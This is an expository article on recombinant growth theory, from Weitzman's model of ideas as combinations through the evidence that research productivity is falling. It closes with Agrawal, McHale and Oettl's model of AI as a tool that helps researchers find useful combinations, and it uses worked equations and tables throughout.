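# Recombinant growth and AI: can AI offset declining research productivity?

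## Weitzman's model of new ideas as combinations of old ones (1990–1998)

Recombinant growth is an economic theory in which people make new ideas by combining existing ones. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, formulated it mathematically in the 1990s. He concluded that any economy has far more possible combinations than it can try out, so the work of turning them into something usable limits growth. That conclusion later interested economists who wanted to know what artificial intelligence might do for research, since AI could take over part of that work.

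The hoped-for effects of AI differ considerably in size. AI could speed up discovery for a time, after which growth would return to its earlier rate. It could raise the long-run growth rate, the constant rate an economy settles at after temporary effects fade. Or it could end the fall in research productivity, which is roughly the growth an economy gets from each researcher. An argument can establish one of these claims without establishing the others.

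### Ideas and long-run growth

An hour of work in the United States produced about ten times as much value in 1990 as it had a century earlier. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) started from the observation that the raw materials had not changed in that time, but the instructions for combining them had become vastly better. People once used iron oxide only as a pigment, but by 1990 they also put it on plastic tape to record video.

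Instructions, unlike machines and skills, are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of a design takes nothing away from anyone else's. A firm pays once to work out a design and can then use it in fifty factories. Because a design, unlike a skill, survives the person who developed it, the stock of designs can keep rising even if the number of people does not.

Growth economists describe the making of ideas with a knowledge production function. This is an equation that gives new ideas per year from the number of researchers and the knowledge stock, A, which is the number of useful ideas that the economy already has. In the general form that Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, sets out, it reads

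new ideas per year = ν · R^λ · A^φ

with R for the number of researchers and ν for a constant. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when researchers repeat one another's discoveries more often. Most of the disagreement is about φ. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make today's researchers more prolific, an effect that Jones calls standing on shoulders. If φ is below 0, research is more like fishing in a pond with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

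Romer set both exponents to 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives a growth rate of ν·R, so a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate forever. Romer acknowledged that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result". He defended the choice by arguing that there was no sign in recent history of research opportunities running out.

If φ = 1, doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this "scale effect", and proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which φ is below 1. The growth rate of knowledge then becomes ν·R^λ / A^(1−φ). The denominator grows with every discovery, so the number of researchers has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady. In the long run, knowledge grows at the rate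 λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, which ultimately depends on population growth. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and n = 1% a year, knowledge grows at 2% a year. Moving a larger share of people into research makes such an economy richer but does not change its long-run growth rate.

The two versions differ most clearly in what they imply for research productivity, which is the growth rate of knowledge or output divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. A country that spends $1 billion on research when skilled workers earn $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers. If it later needs 20,000 for the same growth rate, its research productivity has halved.

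In Romer's model research productivity is constant, but in Jones's it falls as A grows, even when each researcher produces more new ideas a year than before. If φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, as in the earlier example, and the knowledge stock quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many new ideas a year, but those ideas are half as large a proportion of the stock as before. Research productivity in the United States has been falling, according to measurements by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that *Infinite Growth* (2022) cites.

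Neither value of φ came from an account of how people come up with ideas. The power function is convenient, but Jones conceded in the 2004 survey that there was "little reason to believe that it is correct".

### Pairs and seed ideas

Weitzman (1998) tried to supply the missing account in *Recombinant Growth*, which has a working-paper version from 1995. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) traces the underlying idea to Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1934 defined innovation as making "new combinations" of existing resources. Weitzman compared developing new ideas to breeding plants at an agricultural research station, which cross-pollinates its existing varieties to get better ones. Successful new varieties join the collection and can be used in further crosses.

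His example from industry was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. According to Nautilus' *Did Edison Accidentally Create a Vital Superconductor*, Edison wanted tungsten, but nobody could make tungsten filaments yet, so he tested all sorts of carbonized plant materials. Each trial combined one material with the rest of the lamp. Once a combination worked, other inventors could use the bulb as a component in desk lamps and headlights.

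The mathematics starts by counting pairs. With A ideas, the number of different pairs is A(A−1)/2: each idea can go with A−1 others, and halving avoids counting every pair twice. (Weitzman also allows combinations of three or more, which only makes the numbers bigger.) Most of these pairs are old news, since people had the chance to try them in earlier periods. What matters in any period is the number of pairs that the latest additions to A have made possible. Weitzman calls them seed ideas, possible new combinations that nobody has yet developed or tested, and writes their number as H:

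H = (pairs among today's ideas) − (pairs among the previous period's ideas)

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on models of innovation, works through an example in which 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and testing them all adds 49 useful ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 4,950 are old and 6,076 are new. Carrying the same rule forward, and rounding down each time, gives this sequence:

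| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful ideas added | Growth of the knowledge stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,696% |

(The dip in round 2 occurs because round 1 covers all the pairs among the first hundred ideas, while round 2 covers only pairs that include at least one of the 49 new ideas.) For a few rounds, this could be mistaken for ordinary exponential growth. After that, each round adds so many ideas that the previous total is negligible by comparison.

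Economic history also roughly follows this pattern of slow growth and then a sudden take-off. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) built a model in which people combine or modify earlier goods to produce new ones. They showed that growth in such a process must be slow for a very long time and then explode, and they offered this as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. The match with history is suggestive but weak evidence, because other models produce the same curve. In several that Jones reviews, the curve comes from population growth, as more people have more ideas and more ideas support more people. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* describes the empirical support for the recombination view as limited and in many cases inconclusive, although the mathematics is well developed.

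### Why the explosion stops

Growth in rich countries has been steady for a century. Weitzman argues that it has not exploded because trying out combinations costs money.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* assumes that each test costs $1 million. Round 6 of the table would then cost about $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of the United States' 2020 output of $21 trillion. Round 7 would cost $153 trillion, more than seven times that output. From then on, the budget limits how many ideas can be tested, and the supply of untested pairs no longer matters.

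Weitzman's own treatment is more general, because a seed idea's chances depend on how much people spend on it. Let Y be output and s the share of output that goes to research, so that research spending is sY and each of the H seed ideas receives sY/H. A seed idea succeeds with probability π(sY/H). Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the conditions on π: it is zero when spending is zero, it rises with spending but never faster than at the start, and as a probability it cannot exceed 1. The number of useful new ideas in the period is then

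new ideas = H · π(sY/H)

More seed ideas raise this number through the H in front of the brackets and lower it through the H inside them, because the same budget is split among more ideas. An example with the function π(x) = 1 − exp(−0.02x) and a research budget of 1,000 shows how the two effects balance.

| Seed ideas | Spending on each | Chance of success | Successes | Successes if the budget doubles |
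|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 86% | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 18% | 18.1 | 33.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 19.98 | 39.9 |

Going from 10 seed ideas to 100 more than doubles the number of successes. Going from 100 to 10,000 adds fewer than two, and no number of seed ideas can yield more than 20. As the last column shows, doubling the budget barely helps with 10 seed ideas, because most of them would succeed anyway, but it almost exactly doubles the number of successes with 10,000.

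The ceiling of 20 is the budget of 1,000 multiplied by 0.02, the slope of π at zero. This holds for any π of the kind that Weitzman assumes. As H grows, spending on each seed idea shrinks towards nothing, and near zero the curve π is practically a straight line with slope π′(0). Each seed idea then succeeds with a probability of about π′(0)·sY/H, and multiplying by H cancels the H:

new ideas → π′(0) · sY

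Here π′(0) is the number of successes per unit of spending when money is spread very thinly. Its inverse is the cost of one useful idea, 50 units in the example. Spending per seed idea keeps falling because seed ideas multiply faster than knowledge, and knowledge determines how fast output grows. An economy therefore reaches this regime on its own.

To get from there to a growth rate, Weitzman adds a standard production function, Y = F(K, AL), in which K is capital, L is labour, and knowledge multiplies what labour can do. Doubling both K and AL doubles output. Write s_k for the share of output that people save and turn into capital. In the long run output, capital and knowledge all grow at the same rate g, and

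g = F(s_k, s·L·π′(0))

The long-run growth rate g is the value of the production function F when the saving share s_k replaces capital, and the product of the research share s, the labour force L and the successes per unit of spending π′(0) replaces knowledge-augmented labour. Capital grows by gK a year, which must equal s_k·Y, so K = s_k·Y/g. Knowledge grows by gA, which must equal s·π′(0)·Y, so A = s·π′(0)·Y/g. Substituting both into Y = F(K, AL) and taking out the common factor Y/g makes Y cancel, which leaves the formula for g.

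H does not appear in the formula, so a tool that only produced more candidate ideas would not change long-run growth in this model. Growth would rise if the tool got more successes out of the same spending, for instance by picking out the hopeless candidates before anyone paid to test them. If output depends on capital to the power one third and on knowledge-augmented labour to the power two thirds, doubling either π′(0) or the research share s (with the saving share unchanged) multiplies the long-run growth rate by about 1.6.

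The growth rate does depend on L, the size of the labour force, so an economy with more workers grows faster forever. Jones had objected to this scale effect in Romer's model three years before. With a constant labour force, long-run wages rise in step with research spending, so the effective number of researchers and the growth rate both stay constant. Research productivity is therefore constant, as in Romer's model. Any lasting fall in research productivity has to come from something that this basic version leaves out.

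Weitzman did improve on Romer. Jones points out that every model of steady exponential growth needs a strict proportionality somewhere, and that Romer simply assumed his in the knowledge production function. In Weitzman's model, the proportionality between research spending and new ideas follows from the abundance of combinations, but only if π stays constant while the knowledge stock grows a thousandfold. Counting pairs does not guarantee that. George Akerlof is said to have responded to one such calculation by asking how many of the combinations are like chicken ice cream.

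### If combining ideas becomes harder or easier

π could fall over time, because later ideas are complex combinations of earlier ones and may be harder to combine. It could also rise, because inventions such as AI may help people find the combinations that work. Weitzman considered both possibilities, and they lead to very different outcomes.

Suppose that successes per unit of research spending halve whenever the knowledge stock doubles. Once an economy's knowledge and output have both doubled, it spends twice as much on research but gets the same number of new ideas a year as before. Knowledge keeps growing by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking proportion of the total, so the growth rate falls towards zero. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes, in discussing Weitzman's analysis, that whether growth halts depends on how much progress relies on ideas rather than other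 things.

If successes per unit of spending double instead, twice the spending brings four times as many ideas. Each doubling of knowledge then takes half as long as the one before, and the stock of knowledge becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could follow that path to its end, which suggests that some other limit would take over. Steady growth is the case in between. Weitzman's model shows which conditions lead to each outcome, but not which conditions hold in practice.

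### Economies that never start research

Weitzman treats the shares s and s_k as fixed, while Tsur and Zemel let people choose them. Households decide how much to save, and a regulator taxes income to fund research, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. Future welfare counts for less than present welfare, at a discount rate ρ. The model leaves out patents and private laboratories, which Tsur and Zemel acknowledge is an abstraction.

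Capital and research now compete for the same income. Where capital is scarce, another machine adds more to output than another idea, so a poor economy builds up capital first and does no research. As capital accumulates, the return on it falls. If research becomes the better investment before that return drops to ρ, the economy starts to fund research, and knowledge and capital then grow together. If the return drops to ρ first, saving stops, research never begins, and knowledge stays at its starting level. This second outcome is more likely when the initial stock of knowledge is small, because few combinations are available, so more money has to be spent on each one and a useful idea costs more than it would with a larger stock.

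Sustained growth therefore requires that the long-run return on capital, r, exceed ρ and that the economy start with at least a threshold amount of capital. This threshold depends on the economy's initial knowledge and can be zero. Some economies below the threshold put all their income into research for a while, running down their capital, then abruptly stop research and slide into stagnation.

An economy that meets both requirements eventually grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, where σ is higher the more people dislike uneven consumption over time. It also eventually devotes constant shares of income to research and saving, so Weitzman's fixed shares are reasonable in the long run, but not before then. With r at 6%, ρ at 2% and σ at 2, the economy grows 2% a year and invests a third of its income. If capital again has an exponent of one third, two thirds of that investment goes to research, or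 about 22% of income. No country records research spending close to that much, so s would have to cover much more than laboratories for the numbers to be realistic.

Outside capital can lift an economy over the threshold and start it growing. But where r is less than ρ, for example because of corruption or because the economy gets little out of its research, Tsur and Zemel expect outside capital to have no lasting effect without structural change.

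## The evidence that research productivity is falling, and what it means for recombination

In Weitzman's model, an economy with a constant number of researchers can grow at a steady rate forever. The United States has grown fairly steadily since the late nineteenth century, but its number of researchers has been anything but constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much growth each researcher yielded, both for the whole economy and for particular technologies, diseases and firms. (The Jones among them is Charles Jones, who had objected to Romer's scale effect.)

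### How much research it takes to keep growing

Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity from statistics on growth and research spending. They divided the spending by the average income of college-educated men to get the effective number of researchers.

Using a skilled wage to convert research spending into a number of researchers affects what the productivity measure tests. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy imagines an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money pays for equipment, the industry employs 500 scientists each time, but those in 2000 have four times as much to spend on equipment. The test is therefore whether the same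 number of people, with the better tools of a richer economy, can maintain the same percentage growth.

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. The factor depends somewhat on whose spending is counted, ranging from 8 under the narrowest industry-wide definition to 26 under the broadest. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the 18-fold figure in the journal version.

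Some of their other results:

| Area and period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Years for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 13 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7 |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 | 11 |
| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7 | (rose by 1.7) | – |
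| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial, 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| All cancers, per publication, 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 116 |
| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 6 |

In the first row, most of the 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. The rest, less than a factor of 2, comes from slower growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that went into it. At this rate the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

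Some fields and firms are exceptions to the decline. Research productivity in cotton rose if pesticide and herbicide research is included, and productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s, then declined. About 12% of the firms in the three-decade sample also improved. The firm data are the weakest part of the evidence because sales can grow for many reasons other than new ideas, but Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that a study of German and Chinese firms found the same general decline.

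The economy-wide figure alone could mislead. If new products keep appearing, total research can grow while the number of researchers per product, and the progress they make, stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined single crops and chips. The opposite possibility is that research on every existing product becomes less productive but new products make up for it, as cars did when breeders could do little more to improve horses. The economy-wide figure includes new products, and it falls too. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining possibility, that all the extra research went into improving existing products and none into new ones, but they think it unlikely because no growth model predicts it.

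### Is it the ideas or the yardstick?

Much of the dispute over these numbers concerns the use of percentages. Clancy gives a simplified example in which a constant research effort adds 1.5 bushels per acre to US corn yields every year. As yields rise from 100 bushels to 150, annual growth falls from 1.5% to 1%. By this measure, research productivity has fallen by a third, even though breeders still add the same number of bushels each year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

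Their estimates support this objection for computer chips, but not for the whole economy or corn. In Jones's knowledge production function with λ = 1, φ = 0 means that constant research effort produces constant absolute progress. In these terms, their estimate for chips is φ = 0.8, so a researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, and only the percentage growth rate has become harder to sustain. For the whole economy φ is −2.4, and for corn it is −3.5 or lower, so each effective researcher adds less than before even in absolute terms. The objection doesn't apply to the medical figures either, because they count drugs approved or years of life saved, not percentage growth.

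Another objection is that breeders now pursue goals other than yield, such as drought resistance. Clancy calculates that this could explain the corn figures only if the share of research aimed at yield had fallen by 83–95%, and doubts that it fell that far.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide growth by the number of researchers in the same period, whereas research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses value. Allowing for a fixed delay would not remove the trend, since research effort that grows at 4% a year still grows at that rate if the series is shifted by two decades. The loss of value is harder to dismiss. If pests adapt to each new crop variety, part of agricultural research only prevents yields from falling, and yield growth understates what researchers accomplish.

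### Two explanations for the decline

The simplest explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. Nobody can discover penicillin again, and the ideas that remain are harder to find. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond, where the last fish are the hardest to catch.

Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed another explanation in 2009, which he called the "burden of knowledge". Researchers have to learn what a field already contains before they can add to it, and that takes longer as the field grows. They start later and specialize more narrowly, so each project needs more researchers. Bloom and colleagues report that Benjamin Jones found that the age at which inventors got their first patent had risen and that research teams had grown.

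The explanations call for different remedies. If good ideas are running out, even better-informed researchers will have fewer left to find. If the burden of knowledge is to blame, there may be as many good ideas as ever, but fewer people know enough to find them. This seems to be a particular problem for recombination, because someone has to know both of the ideas being combined, or work with a person who knows the other one.

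Some explanations for falling research productivity have nothing to do with knowledge itself. Clancy's OECD review mentions companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the use of citations to judge scientists. A decline with these causes would be easier to reverse than one caused by the nature of knowledge, because institutions can change.

### What the decline does to Weitzman's model

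Weitzman's long-run equation makes the number of new ideas a year equal to π′(0)·sY, where π′(0) is the number of successes per unit of spending and sY is research spending. Spending also equals the skilled wage, w, times the effective number of researchers, S. Replacing sY with w·S and dividing by the knowledge stock gives

growth rate of knowledge = [π′(0) · w / A] × S

The expression in square brackets is research productivity. In Weitzman's long run, wages and knowledge grow at the same rate, so w/A is constant. Since π′(0) is also constant by assumption, research productivity doesn't change. Bloom and colleagues do this algebra for a general model in which each unit of research spending buys a fixed number of ideas. Neither paper applies it to Weitzman's model; the extension here is derived from both papers' equations.

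The conflict with the data is large. With the exponents from the earlier example (one third for capital and two thirds for knowledge-augmented labour), a 23-fold rise in research effort should have multiplied the long-run growth rate by about 8, for example from 2% a year to 16%. π′(0) would have had to fall about 55-fold to match the data.

Weitzman allowed for a falling π, as the previous section described. But once π falls, having many possible combinations no longer guarantees steady growth, so something else has to explain why growth continued.

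### The best of many recipes

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows how a theory centred on combinations can still produce falling research productivity. Weitzman counts successful combinations, whereas Jones assumes that recipes differ in quality and that the economy uses only the best one found so far. A new recipe is therefore worthless unless it is better than that one.

Suppose a recipe's productivity is a random draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance that it exceeds some level x is e^(−x), so very good recipes are rare. Among K recipes, the expected number above x is K·e^(−x). This equals one when x = ln K, so the best recipe's productivity is usually near ln K. The best of a thousand recipes has a productivity of about 7, and the best of a million about 14.

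When good recipes are this rare, even exponential growth in the number of draws, K, is too slow. If K doubled every year, the best recipe would improve by the same absolute amount each year, about 0.69, so its growth rate would fall toward zero. The number of combinations grows faster than that. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each ingredient can be included or left out. Since ln(2^N) is about 0.69N, the best recipe improves roughly in proportion to N.

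| Ingredients (N) | Possible recipes (2^N) | Best recipe (about 0.69N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28 |
| 80 | about 1.2 trillion trillion | 55 |

Doubling the ingredients doubles the productivity of the best recipe. If N grows exponentially, so does productivity, and at the same rate.

N grows because researchers add ingredients, under the same kind of knowledge production function that Jones used in 1995. In his slides, Jones (2023) gives the model's long-run growth rate as λn/(1−φ), where n is again the growth rate of the number of researchers and φ now describes how earlier ingredients affect adding new ones. The rate is lower if very good recipes are even rarer than in the exponential case. Steady growth requires ever more researchers, so research productivity falls, as Bloom and colleagues found.

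Jones's model assumes that adding an ingredient takes work but sorting through the resulting combinations takes none. Adding the 81st ingredient in the table creates another 1.2 trillion trillion recipes, and researchers learn the quality of all of them. The effort depends only on how many researchers there are and how many ingredients they already have, so Weitzman's processing limit doesn't apply. If testing each recipe took resources, K could grow no faster than the research budget, the best recipe would improve only by steady absolute amounts, and growth would fade out. The model therefore shows what an economy could achieve if it had an easy way of sorting combinations, which is the role AI plays in later models.

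### Recombination in anti-allergic drugs

These models provide little evidence about how much real innovation consists of recombination. Jones cites a study of US patents by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that half of the patents from the 1800s combined known technologies in a new way, as did more than three quarters of those from recent decades. But patent offices define the technology classes, which are only a rough proxy for the ingredients being combined.

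Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studies small-molecule drugs, where the ingredients being recombined are physical. Chemists describe these drugs by their functional groups, clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves, and standard software can list the groups in each drug. Teng counts a drug as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had, and as a recombination if it combines known groups in a way that no earlier drug did.

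Teng applied this to patented anti-allergic drugs, including candidates that never reached the market. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were recombinations and 13% introduced a new group. In 44% of new drugs, the firm used at least one group that was new to it but that another firm had pioneered. Novel drugs that reached clinical trials were worth more, judging by stock-market reactions to their patents and by later citations. Over time, novel drugs became rarer and recombinations more common.

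Teng then fitted a growth model to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run, because firms looking for new groups increasingly find ones that others already know. Rewarding novelty raises its growth rate only temporarily, whereas rewarding recombination raises the long-run rate.

The 79% is an observation, but the fall to zero depends on the assumption that new groups get steadily harder to find. We should also expect some increase in recombination from the definitions, since a longer list of known groups leaves fewer to discover and more to combine. The data cover only one class of drugs, which Teng chose partly because its molecules are simple. They exclude vaccines and antibodies, and it is not obvious what would count as a functional group in software or economics.

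### Patents are rising while growth is not

In the evidence covered so far, Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from results such as crop yields, sales or lives saved. If breeders developed excellent seeds that farmers did not buy, this method would show a fall in research productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate producing ideas from turning them into results by using patents as a direct count of ideas. Their data cover patenting by all US firms over 45 years.

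They found that patents per unit of research input had risen on average. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady. What declined was the growth that remained after controlling for patents. In simplified form:

firm growth = trend common to all firms + b × growth in the firm's patents

Here b has held up, and the common trend has fallen.

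According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, the 2025 version of the study found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the ratio varies so much that the rise is uncertain. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled. The study counts a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

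Patents are an unreliable measure of ideas, however. A firm can often cover one invention with one patent or several, and changes in the law or in business strategy affect how many it files. Economists have also used the same ratio to argue the opposite. Bloom and colleagues cite a 1994 survey by Griliches of research on the decline in patents per research dollar. Measures of patent quality also conflict. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, includes one by Funk and Owen-Smith of 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005, in which the average patent became less disruptive. That study used citations, whereas the breakthrough measure uses the wording of patents.

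Even with perfect patent data, the two sets of findings could both be true. As in the earlier example with φ = 0.5, research productivity can fall while each researcher produces more ideas, so a 50% rise in patents per unit of research does not contradict Bloom and colleagues. Jones's recipe model even predicts a rising flow of ideas, since each new record is a small improvement and steady growth takes more and more of them. The steady link that Fort and colleagues found is between growth rates, so it does not rule out falling research productivity either. Growth of 10% means ten more patents for a firm with 100, but only one more for a firm with ten.

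The disagreement is therefore mainly about why new ideas have not brought faster growth, and less about how many there are. Bloom and colleagues argue that each further percentage point of growth takes more research. Fort and colleagues find that firms face a drag that patents do not account for. Asterisk blames markets in which productive firms no longer gain ground on less productive ones. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a US think tank, adds slower labour force growth and political favours for large incumbents. Fort and colleagues did not test the explanations from Asterisk and EIG, which are possible causes drawn from other research.

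The effect of AI that only supplies more ideas depends on whether those ideas are useful. In Weitzman's model, additional untested ideas don't raise long-run growth, because there are already more than can be tested. AI that produces useful ideas is, on Bloom and colleagues' reading, like an addition to the research workforce. If it doubled effective research effort once, that would offset about 13 years of decline in research productivity at the economy-wide rate. Growth would be faster for a while, but research productivity would keep falling. To raise the economy's growth rate permanently, AI would have to permanently raise the growth rate of research effort.

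If Fort and colleagues are right, useful ideas from AI should still help the firms that obtain them, since the link between patents and growth has held, but they would not change the falling trend that all firms share. US firms have had decades of rising patents per unit of research without a boom, and EIG warns that many more ideas from AI might not automatically bring one.

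## How Agrawal, McHale and Oettl put AI search into a growth model (2018)

People can combine existing ideas in a practically unlimited number of ways, yet total factor productivity growth in the United States slowed from 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) argued that these observations can both be true because the useful combinations are hard to find among the far more numerous useless ones. If so, AI could speed up growth by making the search easier.

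Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think AI could lighten the burden of knowledge by finding the existing knowledge that a researcher needs. The number of scientific papers grows by an estimated 8–9% a year, so nobody can read more than a small fraction of them. One of their examples is BenchSci, a company whose software extracts data from millions of papers on how well particular antibodies worked in experiments, so that scientists can choose the right one for their own.

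AI could also predict which combinations of knowledge will be valuable. For example, the drug discovery company Atomwise uses deep learning, a type of machine learning that finds patterns in raw data, to predict which molecules might make safe and effective drugs. Chemists can then concentrate on the most promising candidates.

Most growth models of AI at the time had machines take over tasks from workers. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, people still do the research, and AI changes how much knowledge they can use and how much they discover with it. Agrawal and colleagues mention microscopes and X-ray crystallography as earlier technologies that did the same. Research productivity has fallen despite such tools, so AI would have to do more than they did to reverse the trend.

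### From usable ideas to discoveries

In the model, a researcher can use A^φ ideas out of a knowledge stock of A ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. As the stock grows, each researcher can use more ideas but a smaller share of the total, in this case falling from 10% to 1%. Usable ideas include those that a researcher can look up when needed, so a good search engine raises φ.

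Researchers can combine any number of these ideas at once, so the number of possible combinations, as in Jones's recipe model, is

Z = 2^(A^φ)

Ten usable ideas make 1,024 combinations, and every additional idea doubles the number. (This count includes single ideas and the empty combination, which makes little difference once A is large.)

Most combinations are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. The number of discoveries that one researcher makes in a period is

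discoveries per researcher = β · (Z^θ − 1)/θ

The discovery parameter β multiplies the result. The search parameter θ, between 0 and 1, governs how strongly discoveries respond to the number of combinations, Z. At θ = 1, discoveries rise almost in proportion to Z. At θ = 0.1, once Z is large, 10% more combinations bring about 1% more discoveries.

Setting θ to zero in the formula gives 0/0, so we take the limit as θ approaches zero. For a very small θ, Z^θ is about 1 + θ·ln Z. Subtracting 1 and dividing by θ leaves ln Z, so discoveries become β·ln Z, or β·ln(2)·A^φ. Each additional usable idea still doubles the number of combinations, but it adds only about 0.69β discoveries.

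Agrawal and colleagues relate θ to how far from known solutions an inventor can search. Suppose an inventor with ten usable ideas starts from a combination that works and adds or removes one idea at a time. That gives only ten new combinations to try, out of 1,024. The number of such neighbours rises in proportion to the number of usable ideas, and so do discoveries when θ is zero. A higher θ corresponds to searching more of the remaining combinations. Searching further is hardest when ideas interact, so that one change alters the value of everything else in the combination. They expect deep learning to help most in these cases. But θ also depends on how many useful combinations exist, which no search tool can change.

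For the whole economy, the model multiplies discoveries per researcher by the number of researchers, R, raised to the power λ to allow for duplicated work:

new ideas = β · R^λ · (Z^θ − 1)/θ

With a knowledge stock of 100 ideas, one researcher makes this many discoveries:

| Knowledge access | Usable ideas | Combinations | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 | 6.9β | 10β | 15β |
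| φ = 0.6 | about 16 | about 59,000 | 11β | 20β | 40β |

Raising θ from 0 to 0.2 roughly doubles discoveries when φ is 0.5, but nearly quadruples them when φ is 0.6. The two uses of AI therefore reinforce each other. Predicting good combinations helps researchers more when they have more ideas to combine.

Teams can have a similar effect. In the published chapter, also called *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) let m researchers pool their knowledge, so that a team whose members know different things can use m·A^φ ideas. With 100 ideas in the knowledge stock, φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, two researchers make 20β discoveries working separately and 30β as a pair. With θ = 0, teamwork makes no difference. A team can form only if its organizer has a relationship with every member, so email and file sharing could lead to more discoveries by making larger teams possible. Team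 formation in the model is not very realistic, because the number of teams does not depend on the number of researchers. If the chance of each relationship is one half, there are always three teams, even with a million researchers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find no important new effect on growth in this extension.

### Faster growth, for a time or for good

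Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ eventually falls to zero, because the number of combinations becomes too large for any search technology. New ideas then equal β·ln(2)·R^λ·A^φ. This is Jones's knowledge production function, so long-run growth is again λn/(1−φ), where n is population growth.

Better access to knowledge raises this rate permanently. With λ = 1 and n = 1%, an increase in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%. With a knowledge stock of 100 ideas, growth would first jump to about 3.2%, then settle at 2.5%.

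However, φ is unlikely to be anywhere near 0.5. Trammell and Korinek point out that the model needs φ to be positive, whereas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 estimate is −2.1. At −2.1, population growth of 1% produces only about 0.3% growth a year. The two values of φ measure slightly different things, because Bloom and colleagues measure knowledge by productivity, while the model counts ideas. If 10% more ideas raised productivity by only 1.6%, a φ of 0.5 for ideas would be equivalent to −2.1 for productivity, but productivity would still grow by only 0.3% a year.

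A one-off increase in β, by contrast, has no effect on long-run growth, since β does not appear in the formula, but its temporary effect can be large. Suppose an economy is growing at its long-run rate of 2%, with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and n = 1%, and AI doubles β. Growth jumps to 4%. It takes about 40 years to fall back to 3%, and after a century it is still about 2.5%. Eventually the knowledge stock and output per person are both four times what they would have been without AI.

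AI could also raise θ temporarily. Growth would be faster until the number of combinations became too large for the new technology to handle, and would then return to its old long-run rate. If the increase in θ disappears completely, the gain in knowledge is also temporary. Researchers return to their old methods but have a larger stock of knowledge to add to, so growth stays below its long-run rate until the economy returns to its old path.

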